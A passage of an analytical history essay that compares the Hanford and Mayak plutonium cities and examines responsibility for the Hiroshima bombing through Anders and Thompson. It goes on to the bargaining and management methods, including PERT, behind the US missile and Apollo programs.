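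The good general health of the cities' residents also hid the harm from radiation. In 1998–2010, men who had worked in Mayak's main plants died at about two-thirds of the national rate, and women at about 60 percent of it. Deltour and colleagues suggest that employers had picked healthy people, who then lived in better conditions than most Russians. But among Mayak workers, those with higher doses have more cancer. *Radiation dose rate effects*, a review of such studies, lists an excess relative risk of 0.16 per gray even after leaving out the lung, liver and bones, where plutonium collects. Plant doctors told residents that they were healthier than the average citizen, which was true, but the work was still killing some of them.

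### What residents voted for

Both cities eventually asked residents what they wanted. In 1955, Richland residents rejected a petition for self-government by three to one. That year Congress passed a law requiring the government to hand over Richland and Oak Ridge within five years, and General Electric then put 4,800 houses up for sale. Residents had first option on the homes they lived in, and most paid about what they had paid in rent. On July 15, 1958, they voted for self-government by 2,932 to 724.

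The first vote supports Mumford, since most residents preferred being looked after to governing themselves. The second vote is weaker evidence against him than its margin suggests, because the old arrangement was ending anyway and people now had property to protect. Still, a quarter of the voters had wanted independence when they stood to lose by it, and they campaigned openly for it without losing their homes. Pat Mettil, the first mayor, told Time that Americans "had a right to make their own mistakes".

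Residents of Ozersk voted in 1989 and again in 1999 to keep the city closed, and half of the nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened. One former resident recalled his shock at seeing a beggar for the first time, at age six, on a trip to another city. In 1999, with the Russian economy in ruins, the fence must have looked like protection. The contamination was also public knowledge by then, so the 1999 vote came closer to informed consent than anything in the Soviet period. But the villagers on the Techa, who had been exposed to the plant's waste and received none of the city's apartments, had no say about the fence or the plant.

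Hamblin finds Brown unclear about whether residents were deceived or took part willingly. They seem to have done both, at different times. Officials deceived them about the releases for decades, and when the facts came out, many residents defended the plants against anyone who asked about them.

### Whether the cities were twins

Brown says she set out to juxtapose the two cities, not to claim they were equivalent. Her best reason for comparing them is that their histories were linked. Soviet spies obtained the American plans, and Soviet leaders copied the reactors and modeled their closed city on Los Alamos. Each side's progress also helped the other side's plant get money. She adds that histories of the Soviet Union often measure it against an idealized United States, which is harder to do in an explicit comparison.

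She also used each place to check the other. At first she did not believe farmers near Hanford who complained of vague illnesses, but she reconsidered when villagers in the Urals listed the same symptoms. This argument is weaker, because fatigue and aching joints have many causes and the two groups had been exposed to different substances in different amounts.

The critics mostly accept the comparison but think Brown takes it too far. Coumel is puzzled by the parallel she suggests between Hanford's Black workers and prisoners of the Gulag. The objection is sound, since the Hanford workers could quit. Coumel also notes that only two of Brown's roughly twenty archives were in Russia, and Kojevnikov thinks she filled the gap with unreliable books about atomic spies. Coumel sees the absolute secrecy after the 1957 explosion as a radical difference between the two countries.

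Brown also found that American officials avoided studying their neighbors' health because they feared what the press would do with the results. Soviet officials had no such fear, so they examined the people living along the Techa for generations without telling them why. Secrecy made the Soviet disaster worse, but it also produced much of the best evidence about it. In the United States, public pressure forced the release of Hanford's records in the mid-1980s, according to CDC's *HTDS Guide*, while Ozersk was still not on any map.

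### The sites in 2026

Hanford has made no plutonium since 1987, and its main work is now cleanup. Its tanks held about 53 million gallons of waste when Brown wrote in 2013, and some were leaking. In October 2025, after long delays, a plant there began turning some of the less radioactive waste into glass. Mayak still makes components for Russian warheads. Ozersk remains closed, and Coumel reports that neither Russian nor foreign researchers can get in.

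A US law passed in 2000 lets nuclear weapons workers claim $150,000 and medical costs if their jobs probably caused their cancer. The law does not cover Hanford's neighbors, who had to sue the contractors. The last of those cases ended in 2015. A Russian law passed in 1998 grants benefits to people exposed to radiation by the Techa dumping or the 1957 explosion.

The United States stopped funding the joint health studies after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025, *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*). By then, researchers had expanded the villagers' cohort to 62,904 people. About 12,300 were known to be alive in 2017, and Preston projected that 7,400 of them would still be alive in 2025.

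## Making what one cannot imagine: responsibility in the nuclear programs

Few of the people who made plutonium at Hanford and Mayak wished harm on anyone. The German philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) thought this was typical of the atomic age and part of its danger. He argued that people could cause a catastrophe nobody wanted, because they could build things whose effects they could not imagine. Mumford also worried that the modern megamachine contained no visible person to hold to account.

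Anders, who was Jewish, fled Germany in 1933. He spent the war in the United States, where he worked in a factory for a time, and settled in Vienna in 1950. His main book, *The Obsolescence of Man*, came out in German in 1956. Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) announced the first English translation for December 2025.

### Anders's argument

Anders used the term "Promethean gap" for the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. In a passage from his 1956 book that Dawsey (2026) quotes, he wrote that people can bomb hundreds of thousands but cannot sufficiently mourn them or feel remorse. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders (1957) wrote that a person can repent of one murder and may be able to imagine ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever".

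His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can now produce effects far larger than they can picture, and larger still than they can feel.
2. Picturing and feeling the effects of an act is what normally holds people back from it. So, in his words, "the more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance".
3. Divided labor turns acting into mere "acting with". Each person contributes a step whose result is out of sight, and assumes that the whole is somebody else's field.
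4. A catastrophe can therefore come about without malice on anyone's part.

Anders blamed nobody for the gap itself, but he thought people committed "criminal negligence" if they knew how far their actions reached and carried on as if they didn't. He wanted them to stretch their imaginations and have the courage to be afraid. He rejected the idea that the bomb was a matter for politicians and soldiers, because he thought nobody was competent to decide about the end of the world and everyone therefore had the same right to object.

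The second premise is the weakest. Soldiers and secret policemen killed enormous numbers of people at close range in the same war, so seeing the victims doesn't reliably stop anyone. People can also reject something they cannot picture. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer told Compton that a bomb might conceivably ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air. According to the historian Peter Kuznick, Compton concluded that if the risk was real, "these bombs must never be made", even if that meant slavery under the Nazis. Compton presumably could not picture the end of humanity any better than anyone else, but he understood what it meant. Further calculations soon made such a fire look practically impossible, so his conclusion was never tested.

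### The Hiroshima pilot

On August 6, 1945, Claude Eatherly, a 26-year-old Texan, flew a weather plane over Hiroshima ahead of the bomber *Enola Gay* and radioed that conditions were good enough to bomb. In 1959, Anders read in an American magazine that Eatherly was in a veterans' hospital in Waco after a series of crimes. Eatherly had held up shops and left without the money, and a psychiatrist thought he was seeking punishment for Hiroshima.

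Anders wrote to Eatherly that June. In their letters, collected in *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962), Anders said that technology could now use people "like screws in a machine" and make them "guiltlessly guilty". He told Eatherly that nobody could repent of 200,000 deaths. (Usual estimates for Hiroshima by the end of 1945 run from 70,000 to 140,000.) He thought Eatherly's failure to come to terms with the deaths showed that his conscience still worked. Eatherly replied that people should reconsider their willingness to hand over responsibility for their thoughts and actions to a party, union, church or state.

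Anders had never met Eatherly. Bryden (1962), in *The Myth of Major Eatherly*, an early attack on the book, described how Anders drafted a telegram to Hiroshima in Eatherly's name and asked him to cable back "OK". Bryden thought that Anders was using Eatherly as a cog, just as the Air Force had. He also defended the other fliers, who he believed had decided, on the information they had, to obey a terrible but necessary order. He thought that calling them automata denied their ability to reason and disagree.

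The journalist William Bradford Huie then checked the service records and interviewed Eatherly's family and friends. As Time's *Books* column reported, crewmates told Huie that Eatherly had wanted recognition, and his wife said he slept soundly. The Air Force had eased him out for cheating on an exam, and he had joined a plot to invade Cuba. According to The Spectator (1964), Eatherly never saw the explosion and did not fly on the day of the Nagasaki raid, although he later claimed to have taken part in it.

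Huie's version has problems too. Ronnie Dugger, another journalist, knew Eatherly and saw both vanity and real concern in his peace campaigning. Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*, which reviews all three books, finds that Dugger largely refuted Huie's charge that Eatherly committed crimes for attention. The sources also disagree about whether he took part in the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. Commentary says he flew into a mushroom cloud there, while Time says he applied and was turned down. Anne Harrington, a scholar of international relations interviewed in *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on* (Suri, 2025), still thinks his guilt was profound and says he was the only participant who formally apologized to the Japanese.

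Eatherly was certainly ill. He attempted suicide, and in January 1957 the Veterans Administration rated his mental disability at 100 percent. The cause is much less clear, especially since he had already had a breakdown in 1943. Anders's general argument does not depend on him, because it concerns how people come to take part in a disaster, whatever they feel afterward. But Anders also offered Eatherly as proof that a man who had served as a screw in a machine could recover his conscience, and the record is too unclear to prove that.

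### The problem of many hands

Anders argues that people cannot imagine what they are doing, and that when many people share a task, nobody can say who is to blame. These claims are easily confused, but either problem can occur without the other. A man who launches a missile by himself might have no idea what it will do to a city, but everyone would know who launched it. If a committee made the decision, its members might vividly picture the burning city, and it could still be unclear which of them had decided.

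The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called the second difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson thinks people give up too quickly on holding individuals responsible. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he holds a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

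People often excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the job anyway. Thompson answers that if this excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else been ready to do the same. Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and people who have only bad options still have a choice.

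The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb is a useful case. The bomb was a kind of gun, which fired one piece of uranium-235 down a barrel at another so that together they could sustain an explosive chain reaction. The piece that it fired passed through these hands, among others:

| Who | What they did | What they knew | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators at Oak Ridge | kept needles on a control panel within range | a false account of the work | yes, by quitting |
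| Army couriers | took the enriched uranium to New Mexico by train | probably little | no, under orders |
| Los Alamos metallurgists | turned it into metal and shaped it | that it was for an atomic bomb | civilians could resign |
| Crew of the cruiser *Indianapolis* | carried it to the island of Tinian | that the cargo was important | no, under orders |
| Eatherly | reported the weather | that the bomb was immensely powerful | only by disobeying |
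| Thomas Ferebee, bombardier | released the bomb over the city | the same | only by disobeying |

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the ship brought the bomb's main assembly and transport planes brought the remaining parts. Elsewhere in the project, members of the same family could know very different amounts about the work. In The Georgia Review's *Hell and Reason*, Charles Fisk, not quite eighteen, writes home from the Chicago laboratory that he solders circuits without understanding their purpose. His uncle Joyce Stearns, a physicist there, had got him the job. In May 1945, Stearns presented a list of possible cities to the committee choosing targets.

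Thompson advises describing an outcome precisely before assigning responsibility for it, which helps in Eatherly's case. Sweeney, who piloted the instrument plane, explains in his oral history, *Major General Charles W. Sweeney, U.S.A.F. (Ret.)*, that two other weather planes were flying over Kokura and Nagasaki that morning. If Eatherly had reported heavy cloud, the bomb would probably have fallen on one of those cities. His message helped determine which city the Americans destroyed, but not whether they would destroy one.

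### What the scientists foresaw

Many of the scientists understood well what they were making. On June 11, 1945, seven of them at Chicago, led by James Franck, signed a report to Stimson opposing a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed first showing the bomb to international observers, in a desert or on a barren island. They predicted that other countries would have bombs within a few years, that there would be no good defense, and that a surprise attack would make an arms race much harder to prevent. Much of this proved correct. They reached these predictions mainly by reasoning about what governments would do, and they wrote far more about the arms race than about the people who would die in Japan.

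Stearns signed too, a month after presenting his list of cities. He could evidently see the danger and still do the work, which is hard to explain as a failure of imagination.

Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide accepted it for Stimson. Four senior physicists, Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, then advised on the question. On June 16, they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised. This is much like the attitude Anders complained of, except that the four men disclaimed competence in the same document as their advice.

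In July, Szilard circulated a petition asking the President not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the moral questions even then. Seventy people at Chicago signed the final version, dated July 17. Oppenheimer opposed circulating it at Los Alamos. Teller declined to sign, telling Szilard that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and that no protest would save their souls.

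Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as the rules required. It passed through Compton and an Army officer to Groves, who forwarded it to Stimson's office on August 1. By then Stimson's department had issued the bombing order, and Truman, who was abroad, almost certainly never saw the petition. Each man in the chain could say that he had passed it on. Groves bears more responsibility than the others because he held it for days, and Thompson's method is good for identifying such differences.

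The petition did not represent every scientist's view. In a poll of 150 scientists at the same laboratory that month, 15 percent favored using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 percent, wanted a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, though that phrase could include an attack on a city.

Some evidence also supports Anders. Farrell (1995), in *Making (Common) Sense of the Bomb in the First Nuclear War*, argues that scientists made sense of the bomb first as science, then as technology and only third as a weapon. By Compton's account, Oppenheimer estimated in May that it would kill about 20,000 people, assuming they would be in shelters. The actual toll was 3.5 to 7 times as high. Most people in Hiroshima were not in shelters, partly because the authorities had sounded the all-clear after Eatherly's plane left. The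 Nation describes Feynman over a beer after the New Mexico test, close to tears at the thought of all the people around him who did not know they were dead. For him, at least, the feeling seems to have come after the work was done.

### What Truman thought he was bombing

Truman didn't learn about the bomb in full until April 25, 1945, almost two weeks after he became President. In his 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that Truman didn't understand Hiroshima was a city until after the attack. According to the American Institute of Physics, Wellerstein also argues that Truman had no warning of the second bomb.

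The target committee knew that Hiroshima was a city. Its notes described an army depot in the middle of an urban industrial area, and hills that would probably focus the blast. Truman did not sit on the committee. As Wellerstein recounts in Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Truman made only one real decision about the bomb before Hiroshima, which was to back Stimson in taking Kyoto off the list. Stimson badly wanted to save the old capital, while Groves wanted to bomb it. According to a review by the Society for U.S. Intellectual History (S-USIH), Wellerstein thinks Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, so that Truman came away believing he had chosen a military target over a civilian one.

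Truman's diary for July 25 supports this. He wrote that he had told Stimson to make "soldiers and sailors" the target, "not women and children". Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* adds that he kept saying no civilians had died until reports of the death toll began to arrive. The bombing order, which Groves had drafted, also went out on July 25. It named four cities and told the Air Force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so bombing Nagasaki required no further decision from Truman, and apparently no one consulted him about it.

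On August 10, Truman ordered that there be no further atomic attacks without his express permission. According to Wallace's diary, he told his cabinet that wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025) calls this order his first decision on atomic weapons. The order is also evidence against Anders, who thought a number that large no longer held anyone back. Truman acted on the number once he knew it, though he too may have been unable to picture 100,000 deaths.

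Wellerstein's case is circumstantial, and historians still argue about it. Truman might have written the diary entry to reassure himself, or with later readers in mind. He also calls the bomb the most terrible in history in that entry, so it would be odd if he expected it to kill only servicemen. Still, Wellerstein's reading explains the August 10 order better than the idea that Truman had known all along.

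If Wellerstein is right, Truman had a partial excuse. But he approved taking one city off the target list and could have asked about the others, so his ignorance was probably negligent by Thompson's standard. Groves later described Truman's role as "noninterference", but Truman publicly claimed the decision as his own, though other people had mostly made it. He called the bomb "an artillery weapon" in a statement quoted by DeSantis (1985) in *A Momentous Rush to Judgment*, and said he hadn't hesitated or lost any sleep.

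### Reasons at Livermore

The wartime scientists had little time to think about what they were doing, but their successors had decades. In the late 1980s, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, began fieldwork among the scientists at California's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs them. He reports in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) that he found political liberals as well as conservatives, and many active churchgoers. Most had a moral case for their work, though many protesters assumed they must be in denial. They argued that the weapons existed to prevent a war and that good ones made their use less likely. Some thought it more ethical to design nuclear weapons than conventional ones, because armies actually use conventional ones.

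These are real reasons, whether or not they are good ones. Anders had already rejected the main one, deterrence, in 1957. He wrote that nobody had ever made a thing purely in order not to use it, and that the United States had used the atomic bomb. His reply is hasty, because a weapon that has been used once can still deter most of the time. But the scientists' defense depends on deterrence continuing to work, which nobody at Livermore could guarantee.

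Gusterson also found that many recruits came for the physics and the freedom to do research, and settled their moral views after they arrived. This could be rationalization, though most people learn the ethics of their profession on the job. His findings are strong evidence against the idea that weapons scientists don't think about what they make, but weaker evidence against Anders's third premise, because the scientists, in justifying their work, left the decision to use the weapons to elected leaders.

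### Whether organization removes responsibility

Secrecy removed responsibility from most of the people who worked on the wartime bomb. An operator at Oak Ridge who believed a plausible lie about her work was not negligent, and she cannot be blamed for Hiroshima in any ordinary sense. Officials had withheld the knowledge she would have needed to be responsible.

The same is not true of the few dozen people who knew the plan and could influence it. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the bombing of Hiroshima was fragmented. Stearns and the committee proposed the city, Stimson put it in Kyoto's place, Groves drafted an open-ended order, and Truman let the order stand without finding out what it meant. Each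 could point to the others, which made responsibility easier to disown but did not remove it. So the Manhattan Project only partly fits Mumford's fifth feature, that nobody is answerable for the product. Historians can name the people who made the decisions, although almost nobody at the time was in a position to confront them.

Thompson admits that even after everyone has received a fair share of the blame, the harm can be larger than all the shares together. He therefore wants particular people to answer for how an organization is set up, so that someone is responsible for the next failure. Truman's order of August 10 did something similar by requiring the President's permission for each further bomb. American presidents have kept that authority ever since. The rule makes it much clearer who would be to blame for a nuclear attack, but it does not help that person imagine one.

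## Who directed the missile and space programs

After August 1945, only the President could order the use of an atomic bomb, but it was much less clear who decided what the country would build to carry one. Over the next two decades, the United States developed several kinds of long-range missile and began a program to send astronauts to the Moon. People who have studied these programs give three answers about who was in charge.

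### Three answers

Mumford argued in 1964 that the system itself was in charge and trapped even the managers and scientists who ran it. If he was right, it hardly matters who wins an argument at the Pentagon, because every side is pushing in the same direction.

The historian Walter McDougall thought the state directed the missile and space programs. In *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985), he used "technocracy" to mean a state that funds and manages technical change for its own ends. He considered the Soviet Union the first technocracy and thought the United States resisted becoming one until the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957. Congress then created NASA and put federal money into science teaching, and federal spending on research and development roughly tripled by 1965. In McDougall's account, Eisenhower tried to limit the move toward technocracy, while Kennedy and Johnson welcomed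 it.

Political scientists who studied individual programs mostly found pluralist bargaining, in which a program results from deals among agencies, armed services, firms and legislators, and nobody directs the whole. Two of the best-known studies are Michael Armacost's *The Politics of Weapons Innovation* (1969), on the Thor and Jupiter missiles, and Sapolsky's *The Polaris System Development* (1972), on the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile.

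None of these writers set out formal predictions, but their views imply different ones:

| | Mumford: the system | McDougall: the state | Pluralists: bargains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | continues if it makes the whole larger | happens when leaders want speed or insurance | lasts while each rival has a strong backer |
| Delay | has mainly technical causes | ends when leaders set a deadline | comes from disputes over money and territory |
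| Cost | rises whatever the purpose | follows leaders' priorities, up or down | includes the price of each party's support |
| Who wins disputes | whoever wants more | whoever serves the state's aims | whoever has more allies, or nobody |

### Two services, one missile

In early 1955, a panel of scientists told Eisenhower that the country urgently needed long-range missiles to deter a Soviet surprise attack. A missile with a 1,500-mile range, based overseas, could be ready sooner than an intercontinental one. *Whose Role is it Anyway?* (Deveraux, 2021), a US Army officer's thesis that draws heavily on Armacost, describes the contest to build the shorter-range missile.

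The Air Force regarded long-range missiles as its own responsibility. But the Army had Wernher von Braun's rocket team at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, and wanted the work. A 1954 agreement let the Army use missiles against targets within its zone of combat operations, but did not define how deep the zone was. The Army argued that it was deep enough for a 1,500-mile missile. The Air Force proposed dividing the Redstone team among the services, but the Army refused.

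In November 1955, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson approved two missiles. The Air Force would build Thor, and the Army and Navy would build Jupiter, which the Navy wanted to launch from ships. Eisenhower agreed "with some qualms". He suspected that Wilson's department had taken months to decide because the services were arguing over who would get the job. The following April, he asked Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, what the Army would do with such a missile. Taylor admitted that the Army had no clear proposals.

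In November 1956, Wilson gave the Air Force sole control of land-based missiles of this range and limited the Army to ones with a range of up to 200 miles. The Army still kept developing Jupiter, a missile "that it could not employ", according to the program's *History*. Deveraux nevertheless thinks Wilson's decision ended the duplication. John Nickerson, an Army colonel at Redstone, leaked secret documents in protest and was court-martialed. The Air Force's supporters also argued their case in public. *The Great Missile Hoax*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, accused the Army of "hawking wild claims" about its missiles.

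In August 1957, Wilson appointed three men to merge the two missiles into one. According to Time, they were the heads of the Army and Air Force missile programs and Wilson's own missile adviser. Unsurprisingly, given their positions, they could not agree. They missed their September deadline and were still deliberating when Sputnik went up. On October 10, Eisenhower approved both missiles.

He raised the choice again in December. The new Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, wanted to see more test flights first, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President, White House, Washington* (1957). Around the same time, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, who chaired a panel of government missile advisers, recommended ending Jupiter. His *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian* pointed out that the missiles performed alike but needed separate ground equipment, training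 and spare parts. The government again kept Jupiter. Thor served in England from 1959 to 1963, and Jupiter in Italy and Turkey over much the same period.

The pluralists explain most of this story. Each missile had a powerful backer, so both survived. Eisenhower repeatedly raised doubts but did not get the single missile he wanted. In May 1956, he told the service chiefs that the arrangement under which they advised him had apparently failed. Even Wilson's firm ruling did not last, because the Army appealed to Eisenhower and within a year had permission to exceed the 200-mile limit with a different missile.

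McDougall's account better explains October 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik settled an argument that had lasted two years. Officials soon agreed to deploy the missiles faster, "largely for psychological reasons", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Governor Adams’ Office, White House, Washington* (1957). National prestige was clearly affecting the timetable by then. But the government responded to Sputnik by giving both services what they had asked for, which a bargain would also have produced.

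### What the rivalry cost and taught

The Air Force had committed about $7 billion to its ballistic missile program by May 1960. GAO's *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), an audit for Congress, called it the largest single military program the country had ever undertaken. The Army spent much less, but nearly half of its 1957 research and development budget went to missiles and nuclear weapons, compared with 4.5 percent for new vehicles.

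The rivalry also let auditors compare two ways of developing the same type of missile. The Army fired every assembled Jupiter on a test stand before flying it. The Air Force began flying Thors 16 months before it could test them this way, and the results were poor. Its test stands were ten months late, partly because it had spent so long negotiating with the contractor over who would pay for them. Thors waited at Cape Canaveral an average of more than four months for modifications, while Jupiters flew within a month of arriving.

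In February 1958, the Army stopped its test flights to fix a faulty turbopump, the part that feeds fuel to the engine. It resumed in May and had no more turbopump failures. The Air Force kept flying and had two more before it recalled its engines.

Armacost thought parallel programs could be justified when a technical problem was urgent. The Manhattan Project had pursued four routes to bomb material in case some failed. Thor and Jupiter offered much less protection against failure, since the same company made both engines and both had the same faulty pump. Two truly different designs would have protected the country better, but the services were competing for the job, and neither had much reason to make its design different from the other's.

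### Polaris and the planning charts

The Navy left the Jupiter program in late 1956 because it did not want liquid fuel aboard its ships. Its Special Projects Office, under Admiral William Raborn, developed Polaris, a solid-fuel missile that a submarine could launch underwater. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960, years ahead of the original schedule.

Many people credited a planning method called PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique). The Navy, the consultants Booz-Allen and Hamilton and the missile's builder, Lockheed, devised it in 1958, according to the computer manual *PERT A Dynamic Project Planning and Control Method*. Planners list a project's tasks and which of them must finish before others can start. For each task, they ask for a best, a most likely and a worst estimate of how long it will take. They then combine the three:

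expected time = (best + 4 × most likely + worst) ÷ 6

An invented missile with four tasks shows how this works, with times in months:

| Task | Must follow | Best | Most likely | Worst | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the engine | nothing | 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| B. Build and test the engine | A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| C. Build the airframe | nothing | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| D. Assemble and launch | B and C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

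Two chains of tasks lead to the launch:

A, B, D: 7 + 5 + 2 = 14 months

C, D: 9 + 2 = 11 months

The longest chain of tasks is called the critical path, because any delay on it delays the launch. The airframe could run three months late without affecting the launch, so a manager with money to spare should spend it on the engine.

PERT also estimates the chance of meeting a deadline. It takes one-sixth of the gap between the best and worst estimates as each task's standard deviation, a measure of uncertainty. If the tasks on the critical path vary independently, their squared deviations add up:

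(10 ÷ 6)² + (4 ÷ 6)² + (2 ÷ 6)² = 3.33

The standard deviation is the square root, about 1.8 months. Sixteen months is two months more than expected, or 1.1 standard deviations, which gives about an 86 percent chance of launching by then. That percentage depends heavily on somebody's guess that designing the engine could take 14 months.

On a project with thousands of tasks, PERT could in principle reveal delays that nobody had noticed. To find out whether it had done so for Polaris, Sapolsky asked who had used the data, and Laufer and Russell (2014) quote the answers. The contractors' executives thought it was the Navy's technical officers. The technical officers thought it was the program evaluators. The evaluators thought it was the Navy's representatives at the factories, and the representatives said it must have been someone else.

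Sapolsky concluded that PERT had nothing directly to do with the missile's technical success, but was valuable for impressing Congress and keeping auditors away. He wrote, "It mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed." In PMI's *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management*, a man who toured Raborn's office for the Air Force recalls being told there that hands-on managers already knew their schedules and problems, but that PERT was exceptionally valuable for presenting the program to Congress. Meanwhile, sailors were reading in a Navy magazine that PERT had given Polaris its "spurt". By 1964, nearly a thousand books and articles had been published on PERT.

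PERT was one of several strategies that Sapolsky identified, and Pryce (2011) summarizes the others in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*. Raborn's office distinguished Polaris from competing weapons, brought possible opponents into the program, and gave up short-term gains to build lasting support. It also avoided designs that required a fundamental technical advance. The pluralists would expect these methods from an office that had to win its freedom from people who could take it away.

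But PERT also resembles the methods of the priests in Mumford's theory, who kept them secret so that nobody could see their errors. Raborn's staff showed visitors charts that few of them could check. These charts were for Congress and other officials who might interfere, whereas the priests had to convince the whole population.

The Air Force refused to give GAO's auditors its internal reviews of delays and problems in the missile program. GAO reported that the Air Force called the records "privileged" and said the executive branch could withhold them, but did not claim military security. This is better evidence for Mumford's monopoly of knowledge than most wartime secrecy, because the Air Force was withholding information from the government's own auditors.

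### The decision to go to the Moon

In March 1961, NASA's new administrator, James Webb, asked President Kennedy for money to start developing a successor to Mercury, the first American spacecraft to carry astronauts. Kennedy put off the decision. On April 12, the Soviet Union sent Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and a week later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On April 20, Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space program that promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

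Von Braun told Johnson that the United States had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first. A landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets had, so their lead in smaller rockets would count for less. Johnson also consulted senators and businessmen, and he could expect most of them to agree. On May 8, Webb and Robert McNamara, now Secretary of Defense, sent Johnson a report recommending the landing. They argued that national prestige could justify a space project even if its scientific, commercial or military value did not. Kennedy announced the goal on May 25, and that summer Congress approved nearly all the money he requested.

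The decision to go to the moon is McDougall's best case. Kennedy had hesitated in March, but within six weeks of Gagarin's flight he chose a goal, a deadline and a political purpose. John Logsdon's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* (1970), the standard study, also treats the decision as Kennedy's response to a political problem. The decision is hard to attribute to a system that nobody controlled, since Kennedy had recently shown that he could refuse.

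After Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing, officials and engineers bargained over how to carry it out. NASA put its center for human spaceflight in Houston, close to the district of Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled its budget. Engineers argued for more than a year about how to reach the Moon. John Houbolt, at NASA's Langley center, wanted to leave the main spacecraft in lunar orbit and send down a small lander. Von Braun's team preferred to assemble a larger ship in Earth orbit, but von Braun endorsed Houbolt's plan in June 1962. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still objected and argued with NASA's leaders in front of the President, but NASA went ahead with the plan.

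Webb, whom Kennedy had appointed to run NASA, disagreed with him even about the agency's goal. In a meeting that Kennedy recorded in November 1962, Webb would not accept that the Moon landing was NASA's top priority and argued for American leadership in space more generally. Kennedy, who wanted to beat the Russians, replied, "I'm not that interested in space." Kennedy set the goal, and the landing took most of the money, but Webb kept his job and went on defending NASA's other programs.

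### How managers coordinated the parts

Bargaining does not explain how thousands of companies made parts that fitted together. If one company makes a heavier engine, another may need to strengthen the airframe, and a third has to recalculate the flight path. On the early missiles, engineers often made such changes without telling everyone affected.

The Air Force began by shortening the chain of command. In 1954, it gave General Bernard Schriever's office in California authority over every aspect of the Atlas missile, and a year later it removed most of the routine reviews between him and a committee chaired by the Secretary of the Air Force. It also hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the technical work, a role that Convair, which was building Atlas, had wanted.

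Stephen Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo* (2002) describes the methods that followed, which people came to call systems management. The most important was control of changes:

1. Managers approve a written description of the design and of how each part connects to the others.
2. An engineer who wants to change something states how this will affect cost, schedule, weight and other parts.
3. The people responsible for those parts review the proposal.
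4. A board approves or rejects it, and everyone affected receives the new description.

General Samuel Phillips brought these methods from the Air Force's Minuteman missile program to Apollo in 1964. They gave headquarters more control, but they also required engineers to know about any work that might affect their own part or be affected by it. Groves had tried to keep people at Oak Ridge from knowing more than their own tasks required, but a megamachine that relied on such ignorance would have had great difficulty building a Saturn V.

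Senior officials still made some technical decisions themselves. Von Braun's engineers wanted to test the Saturn V one stage at a time, but George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, ordered them to fly the whole rocket on its first test. That flight succeeded in November 1967. Formal control had not prevented a fire that January from killing three astronauts in their capsule during a ground test. The managers had not classed the test as hazardous, although the cabin was full of pure oxygen.

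In *Space Age Management* (1969), Webb presented NASA as a model for other large public efforts, and he thought the country could apply what it had learned to problems such as its cities. Governments were already trying this. In the mid-1960s, for example, California paid aerospace firms to study crime, waste and transport, with little lasting result. Success is harder to judge in a city than in a rocket launch, because residents disagree about what the city is for. Webb's own career is good evidence that methods of control were not enough, because he knew he had to win and keep support for a program and spent much of his time on Congress and the universities.

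Formal control can also get too much credit for the missiles. Lenfle and Loch (2010) argue in *Lost Roots* that the pioneering projects of the 1940s and 1950s succeeded by trying several solutions at once and revising them along the way. The idea that managers should define the whole project first and then carry it out in stages came from McNamara's Defense Department in the 1960s. If they are right, people later mistook the paperwork of mature programs for the cause of earlier successes, much as they had with PERT.

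### Rival bureaus in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Moon program had a more divided command than the American one, even though the Soviet Union had no independent press, elected opposition or competing companies. Siddiqi's history of the program describes chief designers who ran large organizations and competed for the support of ministers, generals and the Communist Party leadership.

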